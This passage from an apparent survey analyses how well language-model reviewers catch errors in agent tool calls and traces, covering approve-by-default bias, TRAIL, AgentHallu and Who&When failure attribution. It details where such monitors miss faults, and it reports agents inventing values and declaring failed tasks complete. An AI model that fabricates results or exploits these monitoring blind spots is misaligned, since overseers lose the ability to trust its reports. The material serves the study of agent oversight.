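The reviewers in this test also had an advantage over a live reviewer because they received the whole run at once. They were told to judge each step only by what the agent knew at that point, but a model may not manage to ignore an error message that appears three steps later. The same model would probably do somewhat worse at judging a call that hasn't run yet.

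### The tendency to approve

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 30B and found two patterns. Both models used the label "correct" too often, whatever the human label was, and Qwen did so more than Gemini. Both also had more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or wrong ones, and mostly labeled them correct. The researchers think this is because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses a document that it found. Reviewers also sometimes rejected sound steps because they read too much into a rule or imagined a constraint.

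How readily a reviewer approves depends partly on its instructions. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two reviewers of pending actions in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps with 457 functions. One was their reconstruction of the *ACCORD* reviewer, which rejects an action only if an observation confirms a violation and is otherwise instructed to "default to APPROVE". The other had to write down specific ways the action could be wrong before testing each one with read-only calls. The agent and both reviewers ran on the same model, Qwen3.5 27B, so this was closer to self-review than to a check by an independent model.

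The reviewer that approved by default objected to the action that ends a task in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones, so its objections were, if anything, a sign of success. The reviewer that looked for faults objected to that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. It was also much stricter earlier on, and rejected 54.4% of all the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for the approve-by-default reviewer. On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 84.7% of the time with the fault-finding reviewer, 63.5% with the approve-by-default reviewer and 58.4% with no reviewer.

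The 20.7% is not quite a detection rate, because a justified objection can lead the agent to fix its work, which moves the task from the failed group to the successful one. The failed group therefore holds mainly the cases that review did not rescue. Still, even the stricter reviewer let the agent declare completion in about four fifths of the failed tasks. Many of these failures were actions the agent omitted, which a reviewer of proposed actions never sees.

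On other material, models can reject too much. Zhao and colleagues asked models to tell real scientific papers from fabricated ones in the output of a search tool. GPT-5 Mini flagged 87% of the fabricated papers but also 82% of the real ones. Llama 3.2 11B flagged only 5% of the fabricated papers and 32% of the real ones. Neither model could usefully tell the two groups apart, although their detection rates for fabricated papers differed by 82 percentage points.

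### Choosing the better of two calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviewer an easier question. The reviewer reads the tool descriptions, the history and two candidate actions, then chooses the correct one. Exactly one action in each pair is correct, so guessing gets half of the pairs right on average.

The 984 pairs come from four tool-use benchmarks, and the researchers built them in two ways. In offline sampling, they followed a known correct run up to some step and asked a model what it would do next. If its action differed from the correct one in the tool or an important argument, the two actions formed a pair. Each of these pairs isolates one mistake after a series of correct steps. In online sampling, a model attempted the whole task, and the researchers kept only the failures. A language model with access to the correct solution then identified the first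 wrong step and wrote a correction for it. These pairs include the messier history of a real attempt, but their accuracy depends on whether the annotating model found the right step.

A task can usually be done correctly in more than one way, so some actions labeled "wrong" may be fine. The researchers therefore had three models vote on every pair. They kept a pair if all three models agreed with its label, dropped it if all three disagreed with it, and had humans check some of the rest. In a random sample of 100 results, humans agreed with the models 96% of the time.

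| Reviewer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Math-Shepherd (reward model for mathematics) | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
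| WebShepherd 8B (reward model for web navigation) | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO (Qwen3 4B trained on tool use) | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

All four process reward models for mathematics or web navigation averaged between 49 and 53%, no better than guessing. Training on tool use raised the small Qwen3 4B from 49.4 to 78.6%, above every commercial model. But Li and colleagues trained it on other pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, and its lead came entirely from BFCL. On the other three subsets, it averaged 76%, compared with 84 to 85% for the commercial models. The training method also mattered. The same base model averaged 57.1% when trained only to imitate the correct choices, and its score on GTA, which it had not trained on, fell from 63.5 to 38.1%.

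All three commercial models score below 50% in the BFCL column, although with 111 test pairs a score of 44% is hard to distinguish from guessing. One published example suggests a reason. A user wants files copied into a folder called "backup_tests". The wrong action calls the copy tool with a path, while the right action changes the working directory first, because this tool accepts only local names. The wrong action looks like the more direct answer to the request, so a reviewer that overlooks the restriction will prefer it.

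Faulty labels are another possible reason. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that 20.0% of the official BFCL v4 verdicts it audited disagreed with expert judgement, and Li and colleagues used such verdicts to decide which free attempts had failed. The result is also puzzling because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were among the three voting models, so both had preferred the right action on every pair that passed unanimously. Either many BFCL pairs came from split votes, or changing the prompt is enough to reverse these models' verdicts.

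### From a choice to an objection

In a live run there is usually only one proposed call, and a reviewer that scores well on pairs may still approve a bad one. Suppose a reviewer gives the correct refund, for order 4417, a score of 0.9 and a mistaken refund, for order 4471, a score of 0.7. It picks the right call when it sees both, but if it sees only the second and the approval threshold is 0.5, it lets the payment go to a stranger. Seeing both calls also shows the reviewer that the order number is in question, a hint it doesn't get from the bad call alone.

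A forced choice can also make a reviewer look more certain than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models rated pairs of text answers on a ten-point scale, and their average scores for the two sides differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the models had to pick a winner, their choice changed between repetitions on many questions with almost equal scores.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes "pointwise" reviewers, which score one candidate at a time, from "pairwise" reviewers, which compare two, and recommends pairwise comparison where only the ranking matters. Pairwise review is practical if the agent proposes several actions before it executes one, but it can take many more calls to the reviewer. *Mid-Harness* (2026) counts 28 calls to compare every pair of eight candidates, against eight to score each one separately.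 A drawback of separate scoring is that it has to place actions with quite different purposes on one scale.

Thresholds for single calls are also hard to set. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven models estimated the probability that a single argument of a tool call was correct. To accept 80% of the correct arguments in one dataset, the threshold had to be 0.631 for one judge and 0.002 for another. If both had used the same threshold of 0.5, the second judge would have rejected a large share of correct arguments.

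### Why tool calls are harder to check than a derivation

A reader can check a line of a mathematical derivation against the lines above it, but checking a tool call also requires knowing the tool's rules, the state of the system and what the user meant. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a planned sequence of calls can fail: it can use the wrong tools, the wrong set of arguments or the wrong order, or it can leave out part of the request. A judge that is good at spotting one of these failures may miss another.

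Verma and colleagues had six models grade such sequences with and without the correct solution. When the requests were deliberately vague and the models didn't have the solution, their agreement with a rule-based scorer ranged from 77 to 82%, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, and a judge that always gave full marks would score as high as the agents' average grade, so these figures are not detection rates.

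Experiments by Ma and colleagues show more directly what happens when judges can't see the evidence. In one case, an agent booking a rental car correctly used a vehicle number from an earlier search result. The result was 8,560 characters long, but the judges were shown only the first 1,000, which didn't include the number. All four judges in that test rejected the call. The researchers then built cases in which a tool result listed the right value among seven wrong ones. The judges' AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 when the right value was visible. It fell to between 0.40 and 0.49 when the right value was cut off and a wrong one was still visible, with the judges favoring the wrong value they could see.

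When a user does not mention an argument, the correct value is often a default from the tool's description. Even when the judges could read that description in full, they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than correct values from the conversation. They seem to mostly look for a matching value and seldom work out what the value should be. Such a judge would have a good chance of catching the wrong order number 4471, because the customer's message contains 4417, but it would also raise false alarms over correct values that it has to infer.

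Direct comparisons between tool calls and other reasoning are less convincing. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini judged ordinary reasoning steps with an F1 of 0.83 and tool-calling steps with an F1 of only 0.53. But their random baseline drops almost as much, from 0.61 to 0.35, because F1 depends on how common correct steps are in each group. Most of the gap is therefore weak evidence that tool calls are harder to judge. The same work has a more informative result for steps that use slow biological and chemical tools. A small Qwen model judged these steps with 51% accuracy by reading them and 86% when it could run the code, which took almost five minutes per query.

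### Using step scores to pick the better run

A reviewer that is too lenient to block bad calls can still rank attempts usefully. In best-of-N selection, an agent attempts a task several times and a reviewer chooses which attempt to keep. A bias towards approval does little harm here if it affects all attempts equally.

Fan and colleagues tested this with eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks. At least one attempt was right in 77.4% of the tasks, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the attempts. Choosing the most common answer, without a reviewer, was right in 49.1% of the tasks.

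| Reviewer | Judges only the outcome | Judges the outcome, then the steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (2507), thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3 30B (2507) | 37.7% | 43.4% |

Adding step labels helped every reviewer, but two of the five still did no better than the simple vote. The test was also small. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/53, so it probably had 53 tasks. If so, Gemini improved by one task, and Qwen3 30B with thinking, which improved the most, by eight.

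In Zhao and colleagues' scientific tasks, selection by step scores raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by five to seven points on three benchmarks. A majority vote over eight attempts achieved most of that gain, and the step scores added about two points. Li and colleagues also let reviewers choose among eight candidates and found that reviewers that scored better on pairs produced larger gains. Reviewers that had scored below 50% often made the agent's results worse than with no selection.

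## Finding every error in a full execution trace

A reviewer of a finished run has to find the errors without knowing which entries to check or how many errors there are. TRAIL, a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, tests this ability. Its traces consist of records called spans, each with its own identifier. The reviewer has to list every error it finds, along with the error's type and the span it occurs in.

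### The traces and their labels

The 148 traces come from two agent systems. In 117 traces, a manager agent answers research questions from GAIA and delegates the web searches to a second agent. Both agents run on o3-mini. In the other 31, a single coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on the length of its output, to provoke more mistakes, so its error rate doesn't represent ordinary use.

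Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the model and tool spans in order. For each error they recorded the span, the category, the evidence and the impact (low, medium or high). With four rounds of checking, this took almost two hours per trace. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses the same traces, counts 570 errors in the GAIA part, 270 of them with high impact.

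In a check of 63 traces, second readers changed the labels of 5 to 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but people who start from existing labels probably disagree with them less often than people who label from scratch would. The annotators also checked nothing outside the trace, so they would have missed the stale record in the refund example and any other tool failure that leaves no sign in the trace.

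Only four of the 148 traces contain no errors, so TRAIL cannot show how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm on an error-free trace.

### Scoring a trace with three errors

The taxonomy has more than 20 categories, and several concern tools:

- **Tool selection error:** the agent uses the wrong tool for the task.
- **Tool-related hallucination:** it invents a tool's output or abilities.
- **Tool output misinterpretation:** it misreads a real output.
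- **API issues:** the tool's interface returns an error, for example because of too many requests, a failed login or a missing page.
- **Resource abuse:** the agent calls a tool far more often than it needs to.

TRAIL has three main scores. Category F1 measures how well the reviewer's error categories match the annotators', regardless of where the errors are in the trace. It is averaged over categories, weighted by how often the annotators used each one. Location accuracy measures whether the reviewer names the right spans, and joint accuracy measures whether it gets both the span and the category right.

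Deshpande and colleagues give no formula for location accuracy. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They define location accuracy as the share of the reviewer's reports that name a span with an annotated error. Joint accuracy is then the share of reports with both the right span and the right category, so both measures are forms of precision.

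In this invented trace, the annotators found three errors and the reviewer reported four:

| Span | Annotators | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the refund | – | – |
| 2. Searches the help pages for order 4417 instead of using the lookup tool | tool selection error | tool selection error |
| 3. Looks up the order and learns that one of two items has come back | – | – |
| 4. Concludes that both items have come back | tool output misinterpretation | tool-related hallucination |
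| 5. Sends the refund amount in the wrong format | formatting error | – |
| 6. Repeats the call in the right format | – | formatting error |
| 7. Writes to the customer | – | goal deviation |

Two of the four reports (spans 2 and 4) point to a real error, so location accuracy is 50%. Only the report on span 2 also has the right category, so joint accuracy is 25%. The detection rate, as defined at the start, is 67%, because the reviewer flagged two of the three faulty spans.

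For category F1, the tool selection error and the formatting error appear in both lists and score 1 each, while the misinterpretation scores 0, so the average is 0.67. The formatting error counts in full even though the reviewer put it in the wrong place. The two categories that only the reviewer used have no weight in this single trace, but in the full benchmark these false positives would lower the F1 of those categories.

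A reviewer that reported only the error in span 2 would score 100% on both location and joint accuracy despite missing two of the three errors.

### What the 11% measures

The best-known result from TRAIL is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the original test, scored only 11%. Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, explains in its announcement, *Introducing TRAIL*, that this is joint accuracy averaged over the two parts. It is not the share of errors the model noticed. On the GAIA part, Gemini's location accuracy was 54.6% and its joint accuracy was 18.3%. On the coding part, the figures were 23.8% and 5.0%.

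On the GAIA traces alone, Gemini's joint accuracy was twice as high as o3's. The announcement also gives 9.2% for o3, which is closer to Gemini's 11%, but o3 has no score on the coding part because those traces exceeded its input limit.

The table shows results for models that read the whole trace in one call. The last three rows come from reruns by Madvil and colleagues.

| Reviewer | GAIA: category F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | Coding: category F1 | Coding: location | Coding: joint |
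|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.15 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 0.30 | 53.5% | 9.2% | too long | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 37.2% | 10.0% | 0.21 | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 20.4% | 4.7% | too long | too long | too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 29.2% | 14.6% | 0.50 | 7.0% | 1.4% |
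| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.41 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 25.9% | 8.7% | 0.33 | 7.2% | 0.3% |

The three newer models named the types of error in the coding traces much better than the older ones, but none matched Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3 at locating errors. The newer models even had an advantage, because Madvil and colleagues left out the traces that did not fit into a model's input (6 to 9% of the GAIA traces and 23 to 29% of the coding traces).

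Claude Sonnet 4.6's location score of exactly zero is suspicious. According to Deshpande and colleagues, 192 of the 1,010 spans in the coding traces contain an error, so a reviewer that named spans at random would be right about 19% of the time. A model that recognises the types of error fairly well should do better than chance. It may have miscopied the identifiers, which are random strings of 16 characters, or named neighbouring spans. On the GAIA part, a reviewer naming spans at random would be right up to 39% of the time, which makes Gemini's 54.6% less impressive than it looks.

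*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used a stricter test, with one target span per trace, and gave GPT-4o each span's name, status and attributes. GPT-4o never picked the exact target, but it came within two spans in 18% of traces. Always picking the middle span, without reading anything, hit the target in 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the coding traces. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model with a low exact score can still give answers that would help a person find the error.

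### Errors that involve tools

For tool selection errors, most of the original eight models had a category F1 of 0.00 to 0.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.26, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.27 and o3 0.53. Huang and colleagues also found that the models they tested rarely recognised a badly chosen tool.

Models differed in which errors they caught best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67 on misread tool outputs, higher than on most other categories. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.10 on tool selection errors and invented tool outputs, but much higher on repeated calls. An overall F1 score therefore does not show whether a reviewer can catch the tool errors that matter in a given system.

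TRAIL contains few system execution errors, such as timeouts and failed logins. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions alone make up 353 of its 841 errors. Madvil and colleagues found that some single-call reviewers scored a perfect 1.00 on timeouts and faulty tool definitions, but they attribute this to the very small number of cases. TRAIL therefore provides almost no evidence on how well a reviewer catches loud tool failures in a long trace. This is a serious gap. Deshpande and colleagues consider these rare errors the most important to identify, because an agent often cannot recover when an interface fails.

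### A benchmark with sound runs

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 traces from seven agent frameworks, 443 ending in a plausible but wrong answer and 250 in a correct one. The reviewer judges whether the run went wrong and, if so, names the earliest step that caused the wrong answer. It does not have to list every error. The traces with correct answers make it possible to measure false alarms.

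The researchers removed runs that ended without a proper answer. They also removed traces on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all gave the same verdict and named the same step. The set therefore lacks obvious failures and easy cases, so the same reviewers would probably do better on ordinary traces.

Liu and colleagues do not report detection and false-alarm rates, but both can be calculated from their figures. If *d* is the detection rate and *s* is the share of sound runs that the reviewer passes, GPT-5's average recall over the two groups gives (*d* + *s*)/2 = 0.732. Its accuracy over the 443 bad runs and 250 sound runs gives (443*d* + 250*s*)/693 = 0.706. Solving the two equations gives *d* = 0.64 and *s* = 0.83, so GPT-5 caught 64% of the bad runs and raised a false alarm on 17% of the sound ones. The first two columns of the table use this calculation.

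| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right step, all errors | Right step, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 26% | 35.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 52% | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 43% | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72% | 45% | 33.4% | 19.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score for finding the step that contained the error, but this seems to be because it flagged more runs. When Gemini and GPT-5 flagged a bad run, each named the right step about half the time. Gemini also flagged half of the sound runs, so a developer who chose it over GPT-5 for its step score would get three times as many false alarms.

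Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. They include missing calls, wrong arguments, unnecessary tools and conflicts between parallel calls. The five models in *AgentHallu*'s table averaged 11.6% on these errors, which the abstract wrongly gives as the best model's score. Random answers scored 7.2%, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored lower than that. The published percentages are consistent with GPT-5 locating the error in five of 103 tool-use cases.

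Ambiguous labels probably do not explain these low scores. Before discussion, human annotators agreed on the responsible step in 85.4% of the tool-use traces, a higher rate than in any other domain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reviewer has to track how each call changes the environment, which is harder than spotting a false statement. The tool-use traces come from the Berkeley leaderboard, where the commercial models that Li and colleagues tested also had trouble telling right calls from wrong ones.

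### Trace length and reasoning effort

Reviewers do worse on longer traces. In TRAIL, trace length had a correlation of −0.38 with location accuracy and −0.29 with joint accuracy. In a linear model, length accounts for about 14% of the variation in location accuracy, so most of that variation has other causes.

Some traces are too long for a model to read. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With Claude's way of counting, the average GAIA trace has 263,000 tokens and the average coding trace has 728,000, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepts only 200,000. The longest GAIA traces have several million tokens, too many even for models that accept one million.

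Accuracy also falls with length when every trace fits easily in the context window. The traces in *AgentHallu* average only 7.6 steps, yet GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of traces with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Part of this drop occurs because a random guess is also less likely to be right in a longer trace. Compared with guessing, GPT-5 did no worse on the long traces. The drop therefore does not prove that the model is worse at analyzing long traces, although users still get a wrong answer more often on them.

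*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) shows a similar pattern in failed runs, where the reviewer has to name the one critical step. Its method, which tracks how errors arise and develop over a run, identified that step in 52.8% of τ²-Bench runs and 24.4% of SWE-Bench Pro runs. SWE-Bench Pro runs average 120 steps, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Across the whole suite, the method averaged 34.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same model when prompted directly.

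More reasoning helped with location but less clearly with the full diagnosis. Deshpande and colleagues ran o3 on the GAIA traces at three levels of effort:

| o3's reasoning effort | Category F1 | Location accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.296 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| Medium | 0.277 | 37.3% | 10.4% |
| Low | 0.264 | 33.1% | 7.1% |

They describe a steady decline in all three scores as effort falls, but joint accuracy was in fact highest at medium effort.

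### Reading a trace in pieces

A reviewer can avoid long inputs by checking a trace step by step. Liu and colleagues tried this with three models. They showed each model one more step at a time, asked whether an error had occurred, and stopped at the first yes. The average share of correctly located steps rose from 24.3% to 36.6%, but the total input text almost tripled. The models did not get better at judging whether a run had gone wrong at all, possibly because that depends on evidence from the whole trace.

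Two commercial systems tested on TRAIL also split up the work. *AgentCompass* (2025) describes a reviewer with several stages and a memory of earlier runs. The reviewer's location accuracy was 65.7% and its joint accuracy 23.9% on the GAIA part, but these fell to 25.0% and 5.1% on the coding part, hardly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The highest published scores come from Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software. Their system uses GPT-5.4 to rate every model and tool span separately, then rates each agent's work as a whole. Another model translates the results into TRAIL's categories.

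| Madvil and colleagues' system | Category F1 | Location accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA part | 0.547 | 82.3% | 61.6% |
| Coding part | 0.698 | 86.0% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.4 on its own had a location accuracy of 29.2% and 7.0% on the two parts. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the review method limits the scores, rather than the model's capability.

One of their examples shows why they combine both kinds of rating. An agent had to find two airflow values in a YouTube video. It repeatedly called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments, found nothing useful and made up the values. Rating single spans revealed the malformed arguments, and only rating the whole run revealed the poor search and the pointless repetition. Both kinds of rating revealed the invented values.

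The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. A system that rates one span at a time already has the span's identifier, whereas a single-call reviewer has to copy it from a very long text, and this difference alone may account for some of the gain. Location accuracy as Madvil and colleagues define it also leaves out errors the reviewer never reports, so 82.3% is not a detection rate. The category F1 of 0.547 on the GAIA part suggests that the system still missed or mislabelled many errors.

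An independent test would settle some of this, but the public leaderboard that Deshpande and colleagues set up has only entries from May 2025. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the coding part as Llama 4 Maverick's.

TRAIL's labels are a further problem, as Madvil and colleagues themselves point out. When an agent called the scrolling tool with malformed arguments four times, the annotators assigned two of the errors to the tool's span and two to the span of the model that wrote the call. A reviewer that consistently blamed the model would be marked wrong on half of these errors. Reviewers are also instructed to report only the first instance of most errors, although the annotators labelled all four. Some error categories overlap. When an agent skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge, the annotators recorded both a goal deviation and a failure to follow instructions.

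Even when people label errors more systematically, they do not always agree on where an error is. In *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators looked for the root cause of each of 204 failed runs by computer-use agents. Before discussing their answers, they chose the same step in 85.8% of cases. In *AgentHallu*, the corresponding figure was 77.9%. TRAIL's labels are less consistent, so a location accuracy of 82 to 86% is surprisingly high and needs an independent check.

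A reviewer can also name the right span for the wrong reason. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that models scored around 71.5% on location in preliminary tests, but often guessed the step without identifying the actual fault. There is a similar case in the full trace of the airflow example that Madvil and colleagues publish. The final answer gets a low rating of 2 out of 5, but the explanation given is that it "correctly represents the CFM values". A developer who read this would look for a problem elsewhere, although the benchmark could still count the span as correctly located.

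## Naming the agent and the step that made a run fail

Many errors in a failed run do no lasting harm, so a developer can't tell from a list of errors which one to repair. Failure attribution is the task of naming the single agent and the single step that made the run fail. Zhang and colleagues introduced the task in May 2025 together with the Who&When benchmark, and researchers still report later systems' scores on its 184 failures.

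### Which mistake is the decisive one

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. In this invented run, the customer should get 40 euros back for order 4417:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | planner | asks the lookup agent for the price of order 4417 |
| 2 | lookup | looks up order 4471 and reports 60 euros |
| 3 | planner | tells the payment agent to refund 60 euros |
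| 4 | payment | pays 60 euros without checking the receipt it holds |
| 5 | planner | asks the writing agent to inform the customer |
| 6 | writing | sends a message that misspells the customer's name |
| 7 | planner | notes that the customer has been informed |
| 8 | planner | closes the ticket |

Correcting step 2 would save the run. Correcting step 4 would too, because checking the receipt would have shown the right amount. The earlier mistake counts as the decisive one, so the answer is the lookup agent at step 2. The misspelt name is also an error, but it isn't decisive because correcting it would leave the refund wrong.

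Who&When has two parts. The 126 algorithm-generated failures come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of GPT-4o agents for each question. These logs have at most ten steps. The 58 hand-crafted failures come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents with roles such as browsing the web and reading files, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps. Both parts use questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, another collection of real-world questions.

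Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours, or just under half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. The three discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. They may not have followed the definition exactly, because Zhang and colleagues write that the annotators had to pick the most severe of several mistakes, and that severity can be subjective. In the example, an annotator looking for the most severe mistake might well choose step 4, where the money leaves the account.

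### Three ways to read the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures, mainly with GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** the model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model sees one more step at a time and says whether that step contains a mistake. The first yes ends the search, and that step and its agent become the answer.
- **Binary search:** the model reads the whole log and says which half contains the mistake. It then reads only that half and chooses again, until one step remains. In the refund example, correct choices would lead from steps 1–8 to 1–4, then 1–2, then 2.

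Each procedure was run with and without the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to solve. A developer who debugs on a test set has that answer, but a reviewer of live work usually doesn't.

| Procedure | Correct answer given | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
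| All at once | yes | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| All at once | no | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | yes | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Step by step | no | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | yes | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | no | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

The best results in the abstract are 53.5% for naming the agent, from reading the run all at once, and 14.2% for naming the step, from reading it step by step. Each figure is an average over both parts and both conditions.

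Two of the chance figures look doubtful. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* gives 12.0% instead of 19.1% as chance for steps in the algorithm-generated part. The lower figure fits better because these logs average 8.7 steps. By that figure, reading the whole log at once is about as accurate as guessing the step, rather than worse. The other doubtful figure is the 12% for agents in the hand-crafted part, since a uniform guess among five agents would be right 20% of the time. The model's 53 to 55% is well above both figures.

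Zhang and colleagues attribute the procedures' opposite strengths to how much of the log the model sees. Reading the whole log helps the model identify the responsible agent, because responsibility depends on how the agents' contributions fit together. A step-by-step reviewer may accuse an agent before the more serious mistake has appeared. Step-by-step reading helps with finding the exact step, which requires close attention to details that language models often lose in long texts. Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit from step-by-step reading in *AgentHallu*.

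It is also easier to name the right agent than the right step. In the refund run, the planner acts in five of the eight steps, so if the planner were at fault, a reviewer could name the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the Magentic-One logs, the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent, so a model that tends to blame that agent will often be right without having found the mistake.

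Both sequential procedures are weak on long logs. If a step-by-step reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and the decisive step is number 40, the reviewer has a 45% chance (0.98³⁹) of reaching it without a false objection. Binary search needs about six choices for a log of 52 steps, the average length in the hand-crafted part. A reviewer that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time finds the right step in only 26% of cases (0.8⁶). In the experiments, the step accuracy of all three procedures fell to almost zero on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps).

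The advantage of step-by-step reading on the hand-crafted part is weak evidence because the percentages there correspond to only a handful of runs. Reading step by step found the right step in four runs when the model was given the correct answer and in five when it wasn't, while reading all at once found it in three and two.

Combining the two methods raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted part to 12.3%. The model first named the agent from the whole log, then went through only that agent's actions step by step. This used almost nine times as much text as reading all at once. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, reached 13.8% with step-by-step reading alone, while DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

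Developers may not need the exact step if the answer is close to it, so Zhang and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it fell within a few steps of the label. With a tolerance of five steps either way, reading the whole log at once gave a correct answer in 43.1% of the hand-crafted runs, and reading it step by step did so in 33.6%. But the tolerance also makes a random guess more likely to be correct. The window contains between 6 and 11 steps, depending on how close the label is to the end of the log, which raises chance from 4.2% to between 25 and 46%. Neither method did clearly better than guessing. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces the later benchmark TraceElephant, uses the same agent, step and tolerance measures.

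The answers were more useful when summed over many runs. All three procedures correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though the verdicts on single runs are unreliable.

### Following an error back to its source

A step can look wrong only because it repeats an earlier mistake, as step 3 does in the refund run. Several newer systems therefore reconstruct how information moved through the run. CHIEF, the system in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), divides the run into subtasks and checks them in reverse order, comparing each with a generated description of what should have happened. It then narrows the search from subtask to agent to step.

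Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, use a longer procedure. A language model carries out each stage:

1. The model describes how the task should have been solved. It knows the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed final answer, but hasn't yet read the steps in between, so the agents' faulty reasoning can't influence it.
2. It summarises the log at several levels of detail and collects steps that depart from this description or look inconsistent.
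3. It labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may simply build on an earlier one, introduce a new error, correct an old one or have no influence on what follows. Steps whose effects never reach the final answer drop out.
4. It keeps up to three candidates and asks of each whether the step introduced the error itself and whether correcting it would have saved the run. The earliest step that passes becomes the provisional answer.
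5. It compares that step with its neighbours, up to two steps away on either side, and can change its mind.

In the refund run, the link from step 2 to step 3 shows that step 3 only carries the wrong amount forward, so the blame moves back to step 2. The misspelt name is ruled out as the cause because it doesn't affect the refund. FALAT does not rerun the agents, so it still relies on the model's judgement of whether a correction would have prevented the failure.

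*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ErrorProbe, a system that starts from the symptom, such as a wrong answer or a crash. ErrorProbe tags suspicious steps with failure modes from MAST. It then links each message to the earlier messages it depends on, follows these links back from the symptom and hides everything outside the chain. One model proposes explanations, another tests them by running code or checking conditions, and a third rejects explanations without evidence and gives the verdict. In the refund run, a test could compare the order number in step 2 with the one in step 1.

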